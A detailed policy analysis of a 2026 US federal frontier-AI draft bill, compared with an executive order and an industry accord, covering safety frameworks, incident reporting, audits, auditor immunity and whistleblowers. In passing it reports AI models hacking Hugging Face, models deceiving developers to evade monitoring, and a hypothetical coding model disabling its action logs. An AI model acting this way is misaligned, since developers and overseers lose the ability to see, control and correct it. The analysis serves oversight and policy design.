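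On September 29, Trump signed another AI order, this one on terminology. It made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for artificial intelligence (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The same day, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the event, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

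In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). On December 3 the White House published the first deadlines under the accord (Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026)). By December 31, each of the six companies is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

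The accord adopts the draft's idea of outside audits but does not make them legally binding. A company meets its December deadline by hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for the audit itself.

### The order beside the draft

The order and the draft both deal with the most advanced models, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
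| Legal force | Binds agencies only; a president can revoke it at any time | Would bind developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Coverage | Models above a classified threshold of cyber ability | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus revenue tests for their developers |
| Testing before release | Government access for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Developers assess catastrophic risk under their own frameworks, and licensed auditors examine large developers |
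| Public disclosure | None required | Developers publish their frameworks; incident reports go to the government |
| State law | No provision | Three-year block on state laws about model development |

A statute normally lasts longer than an executive order. Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months, and Trump's successor could cancel this one just as quickly. But even if Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, its three-year sunset would have ended most of the frontier provisions less than a year after the next president took office. Unless Congress renewed it, the draft would therefore do little to achieve the sponsors' goal of rules that survive changes of administration.

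The order and the draft would also cover different models. A relatively small model that is very good at hacking could meet the NSA's threshold while staying below the draft's threshold of 10^26 operations. A much larger model with weak cyber skills could fall outside the order but under the draft, which also deals with risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. The draft's compute threshold is public, so developers can predict whether a model will be covered more easily than they can with a classified test. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would make the executive branch's reviews somewhat more predictable by keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen that shows developers whether to expect a review.

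The order's one advantage on testing is that it gives government experts a way to examine an unreleased model directly, whereas the draft relies heavily on companies' own assessments and on private auditors. That advantage lasts only as long as developers choose to take part or feel they have to.

The order does not change state law. It mentions state authorities only as recipients of cybersecurity help. The administration's campaign against state AI laws is based on a separate order from December 2025.

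## What the June draft would require of frontier developers

The draft's duties would be legally binding, unlike the executive order's reviews, which developers can decline. Section 101 defines the draft's terms. Section 111 would require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan, and a wider group of developers to report on each model they release and on dangerous incidents. Obernolte and Trahan took wording from California's SB 53 and made small changes to it, some of which have large effects.

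### Which models and companies the draft covers

The draft defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on a broad data set and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system built only to forecast the weather would therefore not be a frontier model, however much compute it used.

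A frontier developer is an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. For a large frontier developer, the threshold is $500 million. Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had few customers could stay below both thresholds.

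The draft's definition of an affiliate covers companies linked "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading it leaves out a direct parent or subsidiary. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers direct control too. The omission looks like a drafting slip, but it could matter for a small AI lab that a rich company owns outright.

Under the draft, three companies that had each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have very different duties if their revenues last year were $40 million, $200 million and $600 million.

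| | $40 million | $200 million | $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status under the draft | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire a licensed auditor | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty under section 111 | None | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

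The smallest company would have none of these duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws have no revenue floor for frontier developers. In California, the same company must therefore publish a basic report on each new model and report incidents, although the state cannot fine it for failing to do so. The draft would also block California's law, so this company would have fewer duties than it has now. The sponsors removed the $50 million floor in July, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

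The $200 million company would have to publish the same report as the largest developers. The report includes the results of risk assessments made under a developer's frontier AI framework, but this company would not have to have a framework and, without one, could apparently leave those parts empty. California requires only basic facts from a company of this size and cannot fine it. The draft would expose it to the same daily penalty as the largest developers, so its legal risk would rise more than theirs.

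The $600 million company would have every duty in the table. A company that first passed $500 million in revenue after the law's first year would become a large developer on January 1 and would need a framework that same day.

The law firm McGuireWoods expects the draft to affect relatively few leading developers, which is probably right. The firm also describes the mandatory duties as applying primarily to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but the reporting duties start at $50 million.

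### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

The framework and the reports are mainly about catastrophic risk. The draft keeps California's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. As in California, the harm must come from one of three kinds of model behavior. The first is helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The draft counts any such help that is not publicly available, while California counts only expert-level help. The other two, which match California's, are carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of the developer or user.

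The human oversight condition leaves out a lot of misuse. If a criminal used a model to attack a power grid but directed each step, the model would have had human oversight, so the attack would probably not count, however much damage it did.

In another respect, the draft's definition is wider than those in the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, unlike them, it does not require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model ran thousands of small frauds on its own and together they cost victims more than $1 billion, the draft could cover them, while California's law probably would not.

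The draft's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, as California's does. A developer would not have to count a lawful military cyber operation as a catastrophic risk, even if the operation used its model. The model itself would not be exempt, so a developer that supplied a frontier model to the Pentagon would still have to cover the model in its framework and publish a report on it, though the developer could redact information to protect national security.

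The draft defines a critical safety incident as unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (including their theft or alteration), a failure of the model's risk-mitigation measures, or a loss of control of the model. Unlike California's versions of the first and third, none of these requires that anyone be hurt. Under the draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' hack of Hugging Face as a loss of control, even though no one was injured.

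The second event on the list is much too broad as written. Users regularly find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Each one is arguably a failure of a risk-mitigation measure, so a developer might have to report every jailbreak it discovered, including harmless ones. The draft would also require the director of CAISI to review every report. The Commerce Department could try to narrow the duty through its general power to write rules, but the draft's list of topics for those rules does not include the definition of an incident.

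Obernolte and Trahan also left out one of California's reportable events, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A developer might still have to report serious deception as a loss of control or a failed safeguard, but the text is unclear on this. The FRONTIER Act restored deception to the list of reportable events.

### The frontier AI framework

Within a year of enactment, a large frontier developer would have to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering all its frontier models. The framework would have to describe how the developer handles ten subjects.

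The company must first describe how it uses national and international standards and the industry's recognized best practices. It must explain which capabilities it treats as thresholds for a possible catastrophic risk and how it tests whether a model has them. One threshold might be the ability to guide a person with no scientific training through making a pathogen. The company must also describe how it considers the test results and its measures to reduce the risk when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. Finally, it must describe how it uses third parties to check the risk of a model crossing a threshold and the effectiveness of those measures.

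The sixth subject is how the company updates the framework and decides when a modified model needs a new public report. The seventh is cybersecurity for model weights the company has not made public. The eighth is how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the ninth is the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the framework.

Finally, the framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model will circumvent an oversight mechanism. For example, a company might use an unreleased model to write much of its code. If the model learned to switch off the software that logs its actions, staff could lose track of what it was doing on the company's systems.

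The public would learn little about particular internal models because a company would have to publish a report only when it gives outsiders access to a model. The draft would require CAISI to create a confidential channel for large developers to report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but it does not clearly require developers to use the channel and sets no reporting schedule. The FRONTIER Act adopts California's usual schedule of reporting every three months.

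California's list also has a separate item on applying measures to reduce risk. The draft lacks one, although two of its items refer to "such mitigation" as if an earlier item had introduced it. The omission is probably an editing mistake, since the draft defines a framework as a set of protocols to "assess, mitigate, and manage" catastrophic risk.

Section 111 lets each company choose its own risk thresholds. It sets no maximum level of risk and does not order a company to hold back a model that crosses its thresholds. It does require each company to comply with its framework, which turns the company's published promises into federal obligations. This gives companies a reason to promise little and to word their promises loosely. The draft does not clarify what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that California's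 law, which has the same duty, leaves this unclear.

The draft directs the Commerce Department to write the regulations needed to carry out section 111 and lets it set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of the documents that companies publish. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes this power as one of the main improvements on state law. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare framework that describes its practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI match the detail of its competitors' frameworks, but Commerce could refuse to accept such a document.

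The department's rules could also cover thresholds and methods for assessing, mitigating and managing catastrophic risk. If the department used that power fully, it could replace much of the companies' discretion with federal safety standards. But the draft sets no deadline for the rules, and the power to write them expires after three years. Before finishing a rule, the department would have to publish a proposal and consider public comments. Bullock also doubts that the department would make this work a priority, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

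### The report on each new model

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Giving an outside company access to help develop or test the model does not count as deployment. The draft sets no separate starting date for this duty, so it would apply as soon as the draft became law.

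The report must give a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended use, and any general restrictions. It must also describe each assessment of catastrophic risk made under the framework, the results, how far third parties took part, and any other steps the company took under the framework. Developers already publish much of this in model cards, documents that describe a new model's capabilities and test results. California accepts a model card that contains the required facts. The draft has no such clause, but nothing in it would stop a company from using a model card as its report.

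A developer would also have to publish a report when it substantially modifies a model. Under the draft, a modification is substantial if it significantly changes how the model is deployed, such as by adding a feature or releasing the model's weights, and makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This test is partly circular, since the company would normally decide whether it needed a new assessment, though Commerce could write firmer criteria.

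The draft bars developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements or conveying false impressions about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their frameworks. The ban applies only to the reports on new models, not to the frameworks themselves, and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California's law has the same good-faith exception but is broader in two ways. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, including in interviews and blog posts, and it does not require proof that the developer knew the statement was false.

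The draft would let a company redact its publications to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company would have to describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the original for at least five years. It would not have to send the government an unredacted copy, so officials might have no easy way to check whether the reasons were good. Commerce could set standards for the explanations, and large developers' auditors would be able to see the full documents.

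### Incident reports

Within 180 days of enactment, CAISI would have to set up a confidential channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. A report would have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Frontier developers would normally have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, as in California. The FRONTIER Act cuts this to 72 hours.

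If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Lori Trahan incorrectly gives CAISI as the recipient of this report, as does the Future of Privacy Forum. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* correctly identifies the recipient as law enforcement.

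CAISI might never receive the most urgent reports. The draft imposes the 15-day duty to report to CAISI "except as provided in" the paragraph on imminent danger, so a company could argue that once it has told the police, it owes CAISI nothing. The police force with jurisdiction may have no one who understands AI models, and CAISI, which has people who do, would have to learn of the danger some other way. State attorneys general could miss these reports too, since they can opt to receive only the reports that developers submit to CAISI's director. A sentence requiring developers to notify both the police and CAISI would fix this.

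From January 2028, the director would send Congress and the president a yearly summary of the incidents, without company names. If the draft had become law at the end of 2026, the director would have had to send only two before section 111 expired.

### Penalties and shared enforcement

A frontier developer that violates section 111 would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If the $600 million company published its framework 30 days late, it could owe up to $30 million, or 5 percent of its annual revenue. If it also filed an incident report ten days late, the maximum would rise to $40 million. The $200 million company could owe up to $30 million, or 15 percent of its revenue, for publishing a model report 30 days late. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, $30 million would be 0.06 percent.

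These are maximums, and a court could impose much less. California's law ties the amount to the severity of the violation, but the draft gives courts no such guidance. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal penalties may be less strict than the states', partly because New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeated violation. But the draft is probably stricter for a violation that lasts four days or more, because its maximum penalty would then exceed $3 million.

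The US attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction ordering a company to comply. An injunction may matter more to the richest companies than a fine would. If a company had promised in its framework not to release a model without certain safeguards, a court could presumably order it to keep that promise.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports that developers send to CAISI, and those who opted in could seek the same penalties and injunctions. Before filing a case, a state would have to notify the US attorney general and CAISI and send them its complaint. If earlier notice was not feasible, the state would have to do both on the day it filed. The US attorney general could then join the case.

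Federal lawsuits would take priority over state ones. If the federal government sued a company first, no state could sue that company over the same violation while the federal case continued. If a state sued first and the federal government followed, the court would pause the state's case on the violations that both cases covered. The state could resume only if the federal case was dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. A federal administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore block a strong state case by filing its own suit and settling it for a small sum.

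In its FAQ, the Office of Lori Trahan compares this arrangement to the Clean Air Act and argues that with several enforcers "the federal government isn't a single point of failure." The draft supports this only in part, because states would opt in under Commerce Department regulations for which it sets no deadline. If the department never wrote them, states might have no way to opt in, leaving the US attorney general as the only enforcer.

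### Companies that already publish frameworks

Many of the companies that would have to publish a framework already do, by choice or under California's law. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also give one to the EU's AI Office. For these companies, the draft would change how frameworks are enforced more than what they say.

Existing frameworks differ in how they define thresholds and how often they call for tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some commit the company to deleting a dangerous model's weights if necessary, while others commit it only to pausing development. Section 111 would let these differences continue unless Commerce wrote common standards.

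Companies also revise their frameworks, often without making clear what they have changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and compared the changes with the companies' own accounts of them. Companies did not fully identify 64 percent of the material changes. Even when mentioning the general type of commitment counted as identifying a change, they missed 30 percent. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave these unidentified than changes that strengthened one. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, but the gap between the changes and the companies' accounts is large.

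The draft by itself would do little to show readers what a company has changed in its framework. Like California, it would give a company 30 days after a material modification to publish the new framework and a justification. Zhu argues that readers need a list of the changes, while a justification only explains why the company made them. The draft also defines a material modification as a significant change in how the company assesses, mitigates or manages risk, so a company could make many smaller changes without explaining any of them. Commerce could use its power over the form of publications to require an itemized list.

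The draft would also newly require large developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even if no one had been hurt, and to undergo audits every six months. They could face daily penalties and injunctions. But if the draft displaced the state laws, they would no longer have to send California regular summaries of internal risks or comply with its broader ban on misleading statements. They would also have 15 days to report most incidents, instead of the three days allowed by New York and Illinois.

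## Independent audits and whistleblower protection in the June draft

Large developers would write their own safety plans under section 111, so section 112 would require them to hire outsiders to check those plans. Obernolte and Trahan call these outsiders independent verification organizations (IVOs). CAISI would license them, although IAPP describes them as "state-licensed". Section 113 would protect workers who report violations.

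### From license to referral

To get a license, an organization would first have to send CAISI's director a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe corrective action and verify that a developer had taken it, and how it would keep its methods up to date. Before granting the license, the director would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it audited achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The second requirement is strange, because an auditor cannot make a developer adopt the safeguards it recommends.

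The director would have to revoke an auditor's license if the auditor lost its independence, departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, or relied on methods that new technology had made obsolete. The director would also have to revoke the license if models the auditor had verified fell short of the standard.

Each large frontier developer would have to retain a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The draft does not assign auditors, so the developer could choose its own. The first deadline looks tight. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish CAISI under the new statute and another three months to appoint its director, who would then have about seven months to write rules, consider public comments and review applications. The draft makes no exception for a developer that cannot find a licensed auditor in time. If the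 draft had become law at the end of 2026, about four rounds of audits could have taken place before section 112 expired.

The developer would have to give the auditor timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could impose narrowly tailored security and confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The auditor would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access.

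After each audit, the IVO would send the director a report covering its methods, the developer's compliance, the adequacy of the developer's safeguards, any deficiencies, and recommended corrective actions. A lead partner would have to sign the report and certify that it was accurate and that the firm had no conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer would file its own report summarizing the findings and responding to each recommendation, along with the auditor's signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. Within 14 days of filing that report, the developer would tell the auditor which corrective actions, if any, it had taken.

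Models change between audits, so the draft also provides for supplemental reports. Suppose an auditor approves a company's safeguards in March and learns in May that an update lets the model carry out a cyberattack without human help. Once the auditor concluded that its March finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell CAISI why, whether a catastrophe was imminent, and what the developer should do. The developer would then have seven days to respond, again with the auditor's signed opinion, and 21 days from the auditor's report to describe what it had done. The draft does not require developers to tell their auditors about such updates, so an auditor would have to ask or find out some other way. The director could also order an extra audit, for example after a critical safety incident.

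An IVO could refer violations of section 112 to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who had opted in. If a violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to refer it within seven days. This duty covers only section 112, but the obligation to follow a framework is in section 111. An IVO that found a company dangerously ignoring its own framework might therefore have no duty to alert prosecutors, though CAISI could refer the case itself.

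The draft exempts audit reports from the Freedom of Information Act and does not require developers to publish a summary, which Illinois will require from 2028. CAISI would publish only periodic summaries of findings across companies. If the draft displaced the Illinois law, audits would become more frequent and more demanding, but the public could no longer read the results for a particular company.

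### Two different judgments

In each audit, the auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework and the law, and judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. Checking compliance alone would not be enough to catch a weak framework, because a company could follow it perfectly. If a framework required the developer to test whether each model could help with biological weapons, an auditor could verify compliance by looking for the test records. To judge adequacy, the auditor would have to decide whether those tests could detect the danger and whether the company's response to the results would reduce it sufficiently.

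*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, the Canary Institute's July 2026 review of the draft, compares this arrangement to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate accounting. Under that law, managers design a company's financial controls, and an outside auditor judges both the design and how well the controls work. The review praises the approach because it does not freeze the safety practices of 2026 into law. It also warns that judgments of adequacy tend to turn into box-ticking unless the underlying standard sets minimum requirements.

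Supporters sometimes describe only the auditors' more ambitious task, which is testing the AI products. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped develop the IVO idea, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that verification is "an independent crash test of the products themselves" and not an audit of whether a lab kept its word. The draft requires both. It gives auditors the access to a company's systems that they would need to run such tests, but it does not explicitly direct them to test each model.

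A company that breaks its framework violates section 111 and faces daily fines, but a company with inadequate safeguards does not violate section 112. Fines under section 112 apply to large developers that fail to hire an auditor, refuse access, fail to file the post-audit report or keep records, or materially misstate facts in that report. They do not apply to a company that rejects every recommendation or misses the seven-day deadline to answer a supplemental report.

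Courts could order a company to keep the promises in its framework and to comply with section 112, but nothing in that section forbids releasing a model with inadequate safeguards. Hadfield went further than the text in the Washington Examiner, writing that if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it. Bullock thinks CAISI might try to fill the gap in section 112 through its rules, but he expects courts to be skeptical and wants Congress to write a clear enforcement power into the statute. He says Trahan's office has signaled that it might add one.

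### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The draft defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. It sets no maximum level of risk. Under the draft, this definition sets the safety outcome, applicants propose ways to measure it, and CAISI approves or rejects their proposals and writes minimum requirements for audits. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, instead presents CAISI as the body that would set the safety outcomes.

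In a hypothetical example of how the test might work, a developer expects its new model to produce $20 billion in benefits over a year and estimates a 1 percent chance that the model will help someone release a pathogen that kills 100,000 people. If the auditor values each life at $10 million, the deaths would represent a loss of $1 trillion. At a 1 percent probability, the expected loss is $10 billion. The benefits exceed the expected loss, so the model passes. Changing just one of these estimates can reverse the result.

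| Estimate | Anticipated benefit | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's figures | $20 billion | $10 billion | Passes |
| The probability is 3 percent | $20 billion | $30 billion | Fails |
| The pathogen would kill 300,000 people | $20 billion | $30 billion | Fails |
| Rival models already provide $16 billion of the benefits | $4 billion | $10 billion | Fails |

The model passes at any probability below 2 percent. Auditors have no record of AI-assisted pandemics that would let them tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance, so two competent auditors could easily reach opposite verdicts. The benefits are uncertain too, and the developer, who knows the most about them, has a strong incentive to overestimate them. The result in the last row depends on how an auditor interprets the draft, which does not say whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those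 that people could not get elsewhere.

The benefits and risks of AI are no easier to weigh using real events. Within about two days in July 2026, a mathematician announced that Anthropic's Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939, and OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* cites the first as evidence of AI's benefits and the second as evidence of its risks. To compare them, an auditor would have to put a value on the mathematical discovery and estimate how much worse the next break-in might be.

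The test also compares total benefits with total harms, regardless of who gains and who loses. In the example, the $20 billion might go to the company and its paying customers, while the pathogen might mostly kill people who had never used the model. At the 2 percent limit, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year. If the benefits doubled to $40 billion, the model could pass with any probability below 4 percent, so a more profitable model could be more dangerous and still pass.

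A developer can meet the standard without adopting safety measures that are cheap relative to the harm they would prevent. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would cut the probability of the pathogen release from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, reducing the expected loss by $8 billion, or 80 times the safeguard's cost. The model already passes without the safeguard, so the definition gives the auditor no clear ground to insist on it. A better test would be whether the developer had taken every precaution whose benefit exceeded its cost.

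The draft also requires auditors to assess mitigation for each category of catastrophic risk. If the expected losses were $10 billion from weapons, $8 billion from autonomous crime and $6 billion from loss of control, each would be smaller than the $20 billion benefit, but their $24 billion total would exceed it. The definition refers to the model's overall level of catastrophic risk, so an auditor should add the losses together, but the instruction to report by category could lead some auditors to count the same benefits three times, once against each category.

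There is a reasonable case for considering benefits, because a model that speeds up drug discovery or finds flaws in hospital software could save more lives than it endangers, and a rule based only on risk might keep it off the market. An auditor could also read the word "ensure" strictly and require the benefits to outweigh the risk even under pessimistic estimates. CAISI could make that a minimum requirement. It could also specify how to value lives and which benefits to count, which would at least make auditors' verdicts comparable. Alternatively, the government could set a maximum level of risk in certain areas and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) mentions proposals of this kind without endorsing one.

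### The auditors' immunity from suit

The draft gives an IVO immunity under federal and state law from all claims for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it has audited, if it held a license at the time of the audit. The IVO does not have to show that it did the audit well.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The draft takes its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that law, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. Careless or even reckless auditing would not qualify, and neither would property damage. If a company bribed its auditor and the company's model then destroyed $5 billion in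 property, the owners could not recover anything from the auditor.

A victim would have to prove an auditor's willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The victim would have to describe the misconduct in detail before getting access to the auditor's files, which would be confidential. An auditor that had acted consistently with its legal obligations would win automatically. The draft also requires plaintiffs to describe misconduct relating to a "covered countermeasure" that the injured person received. The sponsors apparently copied this phrase from the vaccine law, and a victim of an AI model could not literally meet the requirement. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Lori Trahan mentions auditors' immunity but not the exception for willful misconduct.

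The case for giving auditors immunity is that few firms would take the work without it. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than the companies they audit. One catastrophe could cost many times what an auditor had ever earned in fees. Auditors who could be sued might turn down the most dangerous models, which most need independent scrutiny. Under the draft, victims could still sue developers.

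But immunity removes one of the main reasons to be careful. Bullock argues that in Illinois, where developers also choose and pay their auditors, only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring auditors that approve everything. The federal draft would remove most of that risk and rely on CAISI to revoke bad auditors' licenses. The draft bans auditors from knowingly misrepresenting material facts in their reports but sets no fine for doing so.

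Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower protection that depends on following established best practices, rather than blanket immunity. They also worry that a developer could sue its auditor because an honest negative report hurt its business. The draft's immunity would protect auditors from suits by the victims of a bad audit, but it would not cover a developer's suit of this kind because the loss would come from the report, not from a catastrophe. A better rule would do more to protect honest findings and would let victims sue over reckless audits, perhaps with damages capped at a level auditors could insure against.

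### Who would do the audits, and who would pay

Hadfield says she and her colleagues at Fathom developed the idea of licensed private verifiers a decade ago. In 2025 Fathom backed California's SB 813 as part of a campaign for voluntary certification that would give developers some legal immunity if they proved they met safety standards, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Virginia ordered a study of this approach in April 2026, after dropping an earlier plan to license verifiers, and Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot in May. The federal draft makes verification mandatory for the largest developers and gives the immunity to auditors instead of developers.

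The Office of Lori Trahan argues that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Brundage and colleagues agree that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, but they think a purely private system would fail. They recommend a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to supervise financial auditors after the Enron scandal. CAISI would play a similar role under the draft. The libertarian Cato Institute worries that the companies CAISI regulates could gain influence over the agency's licensing, but it sees private auditors as a check on an administration that might invent safety problems to block a company it disliked. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, support mandatory audits but would also require a license for the models themselves.

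The draft does not say who pays for an audit. Developers would presumably pay the auditors they retain, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Bullock expects this to lower audit standards in the Illinois system, as auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He thinks the federal version could avoid this problem because CAISI would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and auditors' funding. The draft lacks Illinois's ban on making payment depend on the audit's result, although CAISI could add one.

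A ban would not be enough, because an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Other professions try to limit this pressure by treating a client as a threat to independence once it provides about 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. Frontier AI auditors would have difficulty staying below that threshold. Six companies signed the White House accord in September, and a specialist auditor that worked equally for all six would get nearly 17 percent of its revenue from each. All its income would also come from AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's requirement that auditors be independent of the industry. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors. One option, which Fathom attributes to Anthropic's policy proposal, is to pool the money and prevent developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

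There are also few qualified auditors to hire. Hadfield says the strongest independent work comes from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, small organizations that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit but let other team members hold them if they disclose it, because a complete ban might leave too few qualified people. They also suggest training academics and pairing specialist groups with large accounting firms. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that could win this business, so they have an interest in its growth.

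The paper's survey of current practice, which runs to December 2025, found that frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. They usually tested the model once, under a confidential contract, and focused more on its abilities than on how the company managed risk. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The best existing work, such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, reaches the lowest level. The next level, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires deeper access and less reliance on what the company says. The top two are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

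The draft's access rules would support the second level, an improvement on negotiated access. But even with access, researchers cannot yet say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe, as Hadfield acknowledges in the Washington Examiner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposal for federal AI rules for relying on audit methods that do not yet exist. Hadfield sees the lack of methods as a reason to pass the law, since guaranteed demand would attract money and talent to the work. That is plausible over several years, but less so by the draft's one-year deadline. Early auditors could probably check compliance reasonably well, but their judgments of adequacy would rest on much weaker evidence.

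Some weaknesses would be easier to fix. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that the required reports don't prove that a company released the same model it assessed, so a developer could test one version and ship another. The review suggests registering a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and having the auditor confirm that it matches the model in use.

### Protection for whistleblowers

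Employees may know about problems that a company hides from its auditors. Section 113 would bar employers from firing, demoting, threatening or otherwise retaliating against workers who report an "AI violation", which the draft defines as any violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI. Workers who were wrong would still be protected if their belief was reasonable. The section covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to almost any employer, although the Office of Lori Trahan describes it as a rule for AI companies. A nurse who reported that her hospital was using an AI system in violation of federal law would have the same protection as an engineer at OpenAI.

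Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general or Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or someone else at the company with authority to deal with misconduct. The section does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor under procedures from an aviation safety law. The worker would have to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision, and the employer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The draft allows up to six years to sue, or three years after the worker learns the relevant facts. But the aviation law allows only 90 days to file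 the initial complaint, and the draft appears to adopt that limit, so a worker who waited a year could lose the case before reaching court.

A worker who won a whistleblower claim would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal fees. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest. Employers could not use a contract to waive these rights or force a worker into private arbitration.

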